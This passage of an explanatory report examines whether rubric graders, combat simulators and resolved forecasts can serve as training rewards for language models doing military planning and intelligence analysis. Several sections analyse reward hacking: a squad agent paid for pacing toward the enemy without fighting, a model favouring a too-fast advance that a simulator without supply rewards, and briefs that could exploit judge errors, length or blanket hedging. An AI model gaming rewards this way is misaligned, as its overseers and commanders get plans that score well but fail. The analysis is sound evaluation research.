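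In Gulf Guardian, one of the benchmark's ten invented scenarios, the United States has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change in case political leaders order it. One of the criteria is whether the analysis points out that the two efforts must stay separate, because otherwise the no-fly zone would look like a pretext for invasion.

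Each scenario gives the model ten to twelve documents, some with unconfirmed reports or figures that conflict. The model must turn them into a brief of at most 3,000 words. Experts wrote between 74 and 170 pass-or-fail criteria for each scenario, 1,257 in all, and an AI judge (GPT-5.6) applies them. Most criteria are requirements, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on their importance. The rest describe specific mistakes, such as presenting a moderately confident assessment as a confirmed fact, and cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

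$$S = \frac{\text{weight of requirements met} - \text{weight of mistakes made}}{\text{total weight of requirements}}$$

Suppose a scenario has requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one possible mistake that subtracts 9. A brief that meets the first two requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or about 0.88. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9)/16, or about 0.44. An empty brief scores zero, since avoiding mistakes earns no points.

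### What the models missed

These are some of the results:

| Model | Downloadable weights | Criteria right | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | No | 62% | 0.574 |
| Grok 4.6 | No | 58% | 0.540 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 56% | 0.514 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 56% | 0.505 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 53% | 0.485 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 53% | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 38% | 0.302 |

The test has only ten scenarios, so each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, and the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores. GLM-5.3 may be as good as Claude Opus 5. A state under a compute cap could therefore download a starting model about as good at this task as most closed models.

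Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document states outright, 49% of those that combine several facts, and 33% of those that a planner has to infer. Every model showed this pattern, though the categories are imperfect. For example, the need to keep the two efforts in Gulf Guardian apart counts as an inference, although one of the documents states it almost word for word. Models also did much better at listing what the force must and must not do (72%) than at working out what the commander still needs to know (31%) or which decisions lie ahead (38%).

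Most failures were omissions. A keyword search of the judge's explanations classed 60% of the missed requirements as absent from the brief and fewer than 2% as wrong or unsupported, with 28% left unclassified. The briefs may still contain many errors, because the judge isn't given the source documents and can catch a false statement only if one of the criteria covers it. When a criterion described a specific mistake, models made that mistake 27% of the time, and each model averaged between three and five such mistakes per brief.

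More reasoning hardly helped. The researchers ran five models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Some scores rose and others fell, but none moved by more than 0.08. GPT-6 Astra's score rose only from 0.459 to 0.467 when its reasoning increased from 24 tokens to 3,533. In competition mathematics, by contrast, o1's score had risen steadily with more time to reason. A mathematician can use extra time to test more approaches and discard those that fail, but a planner has no such test for whether a brief has left out something important.

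Removing the word limit helped more, raising the average score by about 0.10 and moving Claude Opus 5 into first place with 0.699. So models can produce some of what they leave out, but they select content poorly when space is short.

### How far four planners agreed

To check the judge, the researchers asked four planners with formal training in joint planning to grade a sample of 190 verdicts, covering ten briefs with 19 criteria each. The planners saw the same rubric and briefs as the judge. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts.

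Raw agreement can exaggerate how well graders agree, because two people who fail most items will often agree by luck. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the 164 verdicts where the planners had a majority, that majority failed 66% of items and the judge failed 57%. If they had graded independently, both would have failed an item 0.66 × 0.57 = 38% of the time and both would have passed it 0.34 × 0.43 = 15% of the time, so they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.78 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.54.

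The four planners had a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.42, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement. Adding the judge as a fifth grader lowered it only to 0.41. In a stricter comparison, the judge did slightly worse than a human. Each planner agreed with the majority of the other three at an average kappa of 0.52, while the judge agreed with those same majorities at 0.46. The researchers picked this judge and its instructions partly for their results on the same sample, which probably raises its agreement scores a little. Claude Opus 5, given the same instructions, agreed with the planners' majority at only 0.34.

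Agreement was weakest on harmful mistakes. For the most serious kind, the judge and the planners' majority agreed on 64% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.21. The published percentages imply that the judge found ten such mistakes in 22 verdicts and the planners found two. Confusing wording may explain some of this gap. A brief "passes" one of these criteria if it makes the mistake, and the researchers later corrected 13 criteria that they had worded the other way round. They did this before grading the twenty models, but they have not shown that planners agree with the judge about harmful mistakes under the new wording.

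The planners' study tests whether the judge applies the rubric as an expert would, but not whether a brief with a higher score is a better mission analysis. Testing that would require experts to read whole briefs alongside the source documents and rate them without the rubric. There is also no human score for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief. A good human staff might score 90%, or it might score 60% because its members' priorities differ from the rubric's criteria. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in poor results for ordinary models, which could help it sell the planning agents it advertises to military staffs in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. The researchers have released every brief and verdict, so others can check the grading.

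### If the rubric became a reward

*MA-Bench* tests models and does not train any, but its figures give some idea of how such a rubric would work as a reward.

The judge's accuracy on requirements looks adequate. If we take the planners' majority as correct, the published figures imply that the judge accepts about 80% of the requirements that a brief meets and 16% of those it doesn't. The difference is 0.63, so by the rule of thumb for random errors, training would need about 2.5 times as many attempts as with a perfect verifier. The models also succeed often enough to learn, since training works by comparing successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task. For example, one of Claude Opus 5's briefs on the Gulf Guardian scenario referred to "willing regional partners" without naming the seven governments that had offered help, while another named all seven.

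But the errors may not be random. A second run of the judge on the same sample changed its kappa by only 0.004, which suggests that it mostly disagrees with planners in the same places each time. Errors of this kind would not average out over more attempts, and a model could learn to exploit them.

The rubric also rewards length. About 87% of its total weight is on requirements. The share was similar (90%) in the medical and scientific rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and training on those made answers longer and less accurate. Without the word limit, models that wrote longer briefs tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.26 under the limit). A developer would need to keep the limit during training, but a model could still invent details that no criterion forbids. The judge might catch more of these if it had the source documents, though each verdict would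 cost more.

The penalties could also teach the model to hedge everything, which would make the brief less useful to a commander. If the judge flags harmful mistakes where planners see none, the model loses up to 9 points for sound statements, and hedging could reduce those losses.

The largest practical obstacle is the number of scenarios needed. A model trained on only ten could memorise what earns points in each. Gunjal and colleagues' smaller experiment with medical rubrics used 3,500 questions. At the benchmark's average of 126 criteria per scenario, 3,500 military scenarios would need about 440,000 criteria. A model could draft many of them, but an expert would still have to decide what a good analysis of each scenario contains. The four planners often disagreed even when they had the criteria.

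### The Air Force's experiments

The Air Force tests a narrower kind of planning in DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies and a military software team spend about two weeks building tools for one type of decision, and the Air Force compares people working with and without the tools in simulated battles. The first sprint, in April 2025, tested decisions about which actions are possible and permissible against something on the battlefield. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the tools made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made.

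In the summer of 2025, DASH-2 tested choosing a weapon for an already identified target. People produced three options in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that some of the tools' options weren't viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of an option that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

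The official account was more positive. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. In one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. Checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take a person 100 hours, so the tools' speed is useful only if a program can do most of the checking.

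In DASH-3, later that year, the tools had to build whole courses of action. A bomber might have several routes to its target, each requiring different support from tanker aircraft, jamming or reconnaissance. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools did this in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable.

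### Who judged viability

*MA-Bench* publishes its grading criteria and how often its graders disagreed. The Air Force has released much less about DASH-3. Henley gives the two percentages but not the criteria for viability, the number of graders or how often they agreed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* adds only that the Air Force evaluated the options. If the graders knew which options came from a machine, or if "viable" meant little more than consistent with the data tables, the figures would not be comparable to those from a blind review by experienced planners.

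The comparison also favoured the tools in several ways. The 97% is for the best of up to seven tools, while the 48% appears to cover all the human options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them work outside their normal training. Most were used to air operations but had to solve problems that also involved space, cyber or naval forces, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Participants received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material before the experiment, including tables of each weapon's chance of success, and some forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

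The result still has some value despite these conditions, because real staffs also work under stress and would benefit from a tool that reliably recalls every table. But people had done much of the work of putting the problem into machine-readable form before timing began. One participating officer described some of the tools' outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

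The companies built these tools for a specific task, and the Air Force did not name them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the planning a language model did. Conventional optimisation software can also assign aircraft and tankers once the constraints are in a table. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can do this part of planning, but weaker evidence that language models can.

### Allocating forces and framing the problem

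The DASH tasks left little room for deciding what the problem was. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) describes a DASH-3 tool that starts with an intended effect and a weapon already matched to it, then works out which other actions would support that effect and in what order. In the project's framework, as Breaking Defense describes it, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

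A program can check much of this step, just as it can check a truck column's fuel and timing. It can reject a course of action in which a bomber can't get home without a tanker, or the tanker arrives too late. It won't reject the use of an infrared weapon in cloud unless someone has written that rule, but adding the rule fixes the error in every later plan. This probably explains how one adjustment could have raised a tool's validity so much in DASH-2.

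No such check can show whether bombing the target would help. In Gulf Guardian, a strike that is perfectly timed and has enough fuel might still kill civilians and strengthen the claim that the United States wants an invasion. A planner has to see that connection before anyone can write a rule about it. Models did worst on this kind of judgement in the mission analysis test, and no program can yet grade it.

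The two percentages also measure different things, so the same model could get both scores. In DASH-3, the 97% is the share of options that would work as plans, and a tool could score well by offering many safe, similar options. The 62% in *MA-Bench* is the share of an expert checklist that a model got right, and a brief can miss a third of the list without containing any impossible actions.

The difference affects which reward a developer uses. Training a model to allocate resources under explicit constraints could use something close to a verifiable reward. That reward would teach the model to avoid impossible plans, but not to choose wisely among possible ones, especially when the enemy can respond. Training a model to frame the problem would still need a rubric, with the weaknesses rubrics have, or a simulator that plays out what happens next.

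The Air Force is moving towards the harder kind of problem. In May 2026 it combined the three DASH functions in one experiment, in which tools identified something on the battlefield, matched forces to it and generated courses of action. One officer said his team used to need up to an hour for a single task and could complete five or six in that time with the tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that early trends showed faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way and he gave no figure for the viability of the courses of action.

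In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a shift from "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". During that experiment, the laboratory's software gave participants immediate measurements of how they carried out the process. Such measurements can show that a crew decided sooner, but experienced planners would have to judge whether it decided well. No one could compare those judgments with the 97% from DASH-3 unless the Air Force published how often the planners agreed.

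## Can combat simulators and wargames supply the reward?

A combat simulator is a program that plays out a battle between two forces, using rules for movement, detection, weapons and losses. It can score a military plan within seconds, which neither a real operation nor a panel of officers can do. Researchers in Germany have trained a language model on such scores, while others use simulators only to test plans that people or models have written. The main drawback is that the score measures success in the simulated battle, and a model trained on it tends to exploit any difference between that battle and a real one.

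### From a plan to a score

A person or a program translates the plan into orders that the simulator can carry out, such as moving a particular unit to a given place at a given time. The simulator then advances the battle in small steps. At each step it moves the units, works out who can fire at whom, draws random numbers to decide which shots hit, and removes the losses. Another program or a person controls the enemy.

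One run says little because luck affects the result, so the simulator fights the same battle many times. If a plan succeeds in about half of 100 runs, the standard error of its success rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or five percentage points. A simple reward subtracts a price for losses from the success rate $S$:

$$\text{reward} = S - wL$$

Here $L$ is the average number of aircraft lost and $w$ is the penalty for losing one aircraft. Suppose plan A succeeds 80% of the time and loses four aircraft, while plan B succeeds 65% of the time and loses one. If $w$ is 0.02, A scores higher, 0.72 to 0.63. If $w$ is 0.10, B scores higher, 0.55 to 0.40. The simulator can estimate $S$ and $L$, but someone has to choose $w$.

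A simulator removes one obstacle to using GRPO for planning, because it can run the same river crossing with eight different plans. It may also be cheap. If each of the 61,440 attempts in the small training run described earlier needed 100 battles, and each battle took one second of processor time, the total would be about 1,700 processor-hours, or $85 at the price assumed there. Detailed military simulators can be much slower. *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, which documents the training software Abmarl, recommends finding a workable reward in a fast stand-in before training in the military simulator JCATS. In the stand-in, an agent given only its own position took 30 minutes to learn to get through a maze with the original reward and two minutes with a softer one.

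### What games have that wars lack

The best precedent for this kind of training is self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. AlphaZero mastered Go in 2017 starting from only the rules. AlphaStar reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, after first imitating human games. In 2022, Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. It also learned from records of human play, because a program that has negotiated only with itself is bad at predicting what people will agree to.

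Games such as Go have fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited replays. A computer can reproduce Go exactly because its rules are complete. Nobody has a complete set of rules for war, and an enemy can change the ones that seem to hold by bringing in a new weapon. The winner may also be unclear, since an army can take a city and still leave its own government worse off. Nobody can replay a war, either. A simulator provides all three, but only for the simulated war.

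Even in a game, self-play can produce a brittle strategy. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for Generals.io, a simple online war game. Training only on wins and losses quickly made the agent aggressive, and experienced players who defended well could beat it. The researchers then added reward shaping, meaning small rewards for progress during the game, in this case for building a material advantage. The new agent took fewer needless risks and won 71.9% of its games against one trained by self-play alone.

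Long games also make it hard to tell which decisions helped. If a model gives 40 orders and wins, the result doesn't show which orders contributed. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) notes that standard training methods for language models are designed for single responses, and adapts GRPO to games with many steps. A model that writes its whole plan before the battle avoids part of this problem because the plan is one response, but it can't react once the battle starts.

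### Systems that train on simulated battles

*Enhancing military decision-making through simulation-guided post-training of Large Language Models* (Becker and Rose, 2026), from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, reports the most direct test so far. The method puts a military-grade combat simulator inside the GRPO loop. The language model writes courses of action, the simulator plays them out, and the outcome determines the reward, so no human ratings or answer key are needed. In a proof-of-concept study, the plans became significantly more feasible and tactically better, even with limited training.

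This is evidence that a simulator can provide a usable training signal for a language model. But a gain in the simulator that supplied the reward could come from learning that simulator's peculiarities. The evidence that the model plans better would be stronger if the gain also appeared in a second simulator with different rules, or if officers preferred the new plans without knowing which model wrote them.

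Most other training on simulated battles uses small neural networks that choose moves directly. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from Airbus and the German armed forces. Its agents carry out a battalion's plan in a simulator called ReLeGSim so that planners can see where the plan fails. Training began with one attacker and no defenders, progressed to seven units on each side, and took 12 days on one consumer graphics card and 60 processors.

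The group first rewarded the agent for approaching and capturing the target and for keeping its units alive. To make the agent follow the plan, the group added rewards for staying near the assigned route, until the reward function took up more than 200 lines of complex code and its goals conflicted. The agent still didn't follow the plan reliably. The group solved this by blocking every move that the plan didn't allow, which also made the reward function much simpler. It had earlier tried letting the agent give orders in ordinary language, but dropped the idea because there were too many possible orders and too many were invalid. Today's language models are better at producing valid orders, and the group is exploring how to connect one to a military simulation.

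Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, reports a clearer failure from a project at the US Military Academy. A small agent controlled a squad of about ten soldiers with orders to destroy an enemy squad in a simulated village. Each version trained in under four hours on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. These are the results:

| Version | Average reward | Enemy killed per episode | Own losses per episode |
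|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| No reward for individual casualties | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three versions with the highest rewards never killed anyone. Corbett attributes this to the agent settling too early on a mediocre strategy, but the agent may instead have learned that walking towards the enemy earned nearly as much as fighting and carried less risk. Under the published reward scheme, destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points plus 0.45 per soldier, or about 9.5 in all, and ended the episode. Each decision that brought the agent closer to the enemy earned 0.002, so an agent that kept approaching for the full 5,000 steps could earn up to 10. An agent that killed no one had no other listed source of positive reward.

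The agent also lost only 0.0008 for each decision that took it further away, so it made a profit by stepping back and forth. A standard repair, called potential-based shaping, gives every situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent only for changes in that value. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, the payments over $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

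The total shaping reward depends only on the start and end states, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. The Generals.io agent used this kind of shaping. It fixes the rewards for progress but can't correct a simulator with wrong rules. Corbett's prototype simulator doesn't let soldiers take cover inside buildings or call for artillery, and it leaves out vehicles, aircraft and weather.

### Systems that only test plans

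In many other projects, a language model writes plans and a simulator tests them, but the results don't change the model's weights. An early example is the US Army's *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), whose prompt included extracts from military doctrine. Yilmaz, Meyer zu Drewer and Moore connected a language-model assistant to CAE GESI, a simulation platform, to help people analyse courses of action.

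*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhengzhou University in China, is the most detailed recent example. It divides planning among several language-model agents and tests the plans in a two-dimensional simulator of aircraft attacking air defences. The score has the same form as the one above, but also deducts points if the aircraft stray from their planned paths. The researchers trained only the opponent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from simulated battles to predict where aircraft would go.

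Huang and colleagues report that dividing the work raised success from 72% to 86%, but they measured this against a simple opponent. Against the trained one, their system succeeded 61% of the time. The choice of opponent can even change which planner looks better. These are the success rates of plans by three ordinary models in the easier scenarios:

| Planner | Simple opponent | GLM-5 as opponent | Trained opponent |
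|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7% | 67% | 4% |

Qwen's plans did better than DeepSeek's against GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, but almost always failed against the other two opponents. Training against GLM-5 could therefore reinforce plans that a better opponent would defeat. The published rates are also imprecise, and some, such as 53.3%, can't come from exactly the 100 repetitions that the paper describes.

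Two papers in the Chinese *Journal of System Simulation* also combine language models with wargames. *Dynamic Task Planning for Wargaming Based on Large Language Models* (Liu, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a group of agents, centred on DeepSeek-V3, that draws up a plan and revises it as the game develops. It reports good planning and instruction-following within that framework, but this is not evidence that a model improves by training on the outcomes. *Construction Approach of LLM-empowered Tactical Wargame Decision-making Agents* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to combine language models with older techniques, including scripted behaviour and reinforcement learning.

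### The simulator that forgot supply

The main objection to simulator rewards is that a model learns whatever the simulator assumes about attrition, morale, logistics and the enemy. Training makes errors in those assumptions worse than ordinary modelling errors, because it reinforces the plans whose scores they inflate most.

Suppose an invented simulator has a column advance on a distant town. A faster advance gives the defenders less time to prepare, so the simulated chance of success rises with speed. In reality, supply trucks can keep up with an advance of 30 kilometres a day, and anything faster leaves the troops short of fuel and food. The simulator omits supply. If a model proposes four plans that differ only in speed, GRPO gives them these advantages:

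| Speed (km per day) | Success in simulator | Advantage in training | True success | Advantage with true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | −1.18 | 50% | +0.55 |
| 30 | 60% | −0.51 | 60% | +0.99 |
| 40 | 70% | +0.17 | 40% | +0.11 |
| 60 | 90% | +1.52 | 0% | −1.65 |

The simulator leaves out supply, so it gives its highest reward to the plan that always fails, and running more battles doesn't correct the error. Its results for the two slower plans are exactly right, so an army that checked it only against cautious past operations would find no fault. Choosing the failing plan is reward hacking, which doesn't require intent to deceive. The model may have no information showing that trucks matter.

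Rules for attrition can cause similar trouble. The classic equations, which Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, say that each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

$$\frac{dB}{dt}=-rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=-bB$$

$B$ and $R$ are the sizes of the Blue and Red forces, and $b$ and $r$ measure how effective their soldiers are. If the soldiers are equally effective, $B^2-R^2$ stays constant, so a force of 1,000 wipes out a force of 800 and has $\sqrt{1000^2-800^2}=600$ soldiers left. In these equations, nobody retreats, surrenders or runs out of ammunition, so a model trained on them would learn nothing about morale. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of this type in a small planning benchmark and states that the check is not a validated model of combat.

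Results in their benchmark also depend heavily on the simulated enemy. Blue won 92% of battles when Red made one random response and 82% when Red could choose the highest-scoring of eight. The plans in this test came from simple random sampling, so the figures don't measure how well language models plan. One setting, meant to change how a scenario was framed, had no effect on the plans, which the researchers noticed because a test of that setting returned exactly zero. A bug that made one kind of plan slightly too successful would be harder to spot, and a model might learn to exploit it during training before anyone noticed.

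Choosing which outcomes to reward adds another assumption. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military decision-making, warns that rewarding only enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating old mistakes about wars of attrition. It recommends also testing whether models respect legal and ethical limits, but a simulator can't penalise a plan for harming civilians unless it represents them.

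### Varied simulators, human opponents and exercises

One reply to this objection is to train in several simulators with different rules. In the invented example, adding a second simulator that models supply correctly would change the average success rates to 50%, 60%, 55% and 45%, and the plan to advance at 30 kilometres a day would get the highest reward. The second simulator can have errors of its own, as long as it doesn't share the first one's most exploitable errors. But simulators built from the same manuals may well leave out the same things. There is also little evidence yet on how well this approach works in unfamiliar battles. Möbius and colleagues vary the starting conditions when they test plans, but still describe generalising to unseen environments as an open problem.

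Human opponents can fix some of the errors about the enemy. The largest published collection of their games comes from MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargame platform. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the platform holds more than 400,000 recorded battles in 225 scenarios, with tens of thousands of human participants and more than 1,000 AI agents. The paper uses these records to create test questions for language models. On questions about complex battlefield situations, people scored 86% and the best model scored 38%, though the models tested are now old.

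People can't play enough new games to score every attempt in a large training run, so developers could instead use the recorded games to train an artificial opponent that plays like a person. But human players on MiaoSuan have to follow the platform's rules. If those rules omitted supply, people would also learn to advance too fast, and the mistake would look like good practice in their games.

Exercises with real troops and vehicles can reveal such omissions, but they are too rare to serve as a reward. They are a weak test even of a finished planner, because telling a plan that works 60% of the time from one that works 40% of the time would take about 50 exercises with each. Exercises are more practical for checking parts of the simulator, such as how far a supply column travels in a day. The designers then need to update the simulator with the results. In *Digital twin battlefield*, Xiong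 and Li (2025) criticize current combat simulations for being unable to update their physical models, and propose simulations that are kept up to date with battlefield data.

Exercises can't show who would have died, so human judgement usually decides the results of combat. War Room (2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in which a language model helped write up the results, but the teaching staff decided the outcome of large battles. Experts can also check a simulator. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, human experts ranked seven plans in the same order as the simulator except for swapping the top two, while a language model's ranking differed more. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The plan ranked last also has the same plan number as the one with the highest success rate in another of the paper's tables, and the paper doesn't explain why.

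### The Chinese military's hopes for simulation

Simulation is especially attractive to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which last fought a major war in 1979. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, says better simulation would train forces that lack combat experience and produce data for an eventual AI "command brain". PLA researchers see AI command as important but distant. Nouwens lists unreliable systems, bias, political risk and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people among the obstacles.

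Simulation can give officers practice in making decisions and generate any number of battles for a model to learn from. It can't supply facts about war that its designers don't know. An army without recent combat has more reason to use simulation, but it also has fewer results of its own to check a simulator against, which makes the simulator's errors harder to find. The PLA can study other countries' wars, but those may involve different forces, terrain and enemies from the war it expects to fight.

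Some news reports make Chinese progress sound greater than the evidence supports. Chen's *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* reports that AlphaWar's developers said in 2023 that experienced strategists couldn't tell the program from a person. AlphaWar could learn from strategists or by playing itself. Playing like a person doesn't mean playing well, though, and AlphaWar was worse than the best human players at coordinating units and using weapons.

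In 2024 Chen reported, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, that a "virtual commander" was leading simulated wars at a PLA college. The program imitates human commanders, including their personalities and weaknesses, and the college confines it to a laboratory. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) may describe the same project, though this is unconfirmed. According to the paper, a virtual commander is needed because forces in existing joint-operations simulators lack a commander who can make intelligent decisions, which makes it hard to run experiments on plans without people taking part. Such a program would be useful for generating training battles. But imitating a commander so that a simulation can run unattended is very different from learning, through millions of simulated wars, to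 command better than people do, and neither the news report nor the paper's stated purpose is evidence that the PLA has done the latter.

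## Can resolved forecasts train an intelligence analyst?

Forecasting is the part of intelligence work closest to having a verifiable reward. Real events settle whether a forecast was right, whereas the result of a simulated battle depends on its designers' assumptions about war. A developer can collect thousands of questions such as "Will this government fall before June?" and have a program score a model's probabilities once the answers are known. Several groups have trained language models this way, and the models' forecasts improved. But analysts also judge sources, detect deception and explain what foreign leaders want, and the outcome of an event is a poor measure of how well they did those things.

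### Why honest probabilities score best

The usual measure is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so a forecaster with any skill should score below 0.25.

Suppose that, given what the forecaster knows, the event has a probability of $q$. The expected score is then

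$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, so the forecaster can't change it. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$, so an honest probability gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If $q$ is 0.7, an honest forecast scores 0.21 on average. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the average to 0.25, the same as always answering 50%.

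Developers reverse the score's sign to use it as a reward. The resulting reward meets all of Wei's five conditions except those on speed and noise.

### What training has achieved

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model received news headlines from before a chosen date and produced a probability. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 software-generated questions and combining seven forecasts for each answer brought the score to 0.190. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

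Websites like Polymarket have a limited supply of questions, so other groups write their own from the news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) does this with open-ended questions. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 generated yes-or-no questions. A separate language model searched later news to determine the answers. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). A model seven times its size without this training scored 0.211.

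The untrained 32-billion-weight model did barely better than always answering 50%, so much of its improvement may have come from learning to state sensible probabilities. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a 106-billion-weight model that searches for its own evidence. Their scores add up the errors over every possible answer, so they run higher than ordinary Brier scores. When several models were given the articles each version had found, the trained version's articles improved forecasts by 0.011 to 0.016 over the untrained version's. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06, so it had learned more about turning evidence into probabilities than about finding evidence. Overall, training lowered the model's error score from 0.731 to 0.626, but it was still less accurate than the crowd.

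Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let the model do its own searching. They trained a 35-billion-weight model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, making about 17,000 attempts in all, and tested it on 265 later ones. The market had put the chance of each event between 10% and 90%. The researchers also looked separately at 104 questions on which the market was most uncertain:

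| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their small model scored better than Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the running cost. But a gap of 0.002 is very weak evidence that it forecasts better. Suppose that on one question the trained model said 80%, Opus said 50%, and the event happened. Had the event not happened, the trained model's score would have been 0.60 worse on that question and 0.0023 worse on average over all 265, enough to erase its lead. Both models also did slightly worse than someone who always answered 50%, although the market price shows that the questions were partly predictable. There is better evidence that training improved calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities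 match how often events happen. The average mismatch fell from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points.

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That comparison relies on extrapolation because its human forecasts date from 2024. That September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by so little that chance could easily explain the difference.

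Training on outcomes may account for little of AI systems' success at forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, explains that the most successful systems had combined general-purpose models with software for gathering research. As far as Mantic, a forecasting company, knew, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Mantic then trained an open 120-billion-weight model on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and tools, it gained only three points.

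### Leaked answers and slow ones

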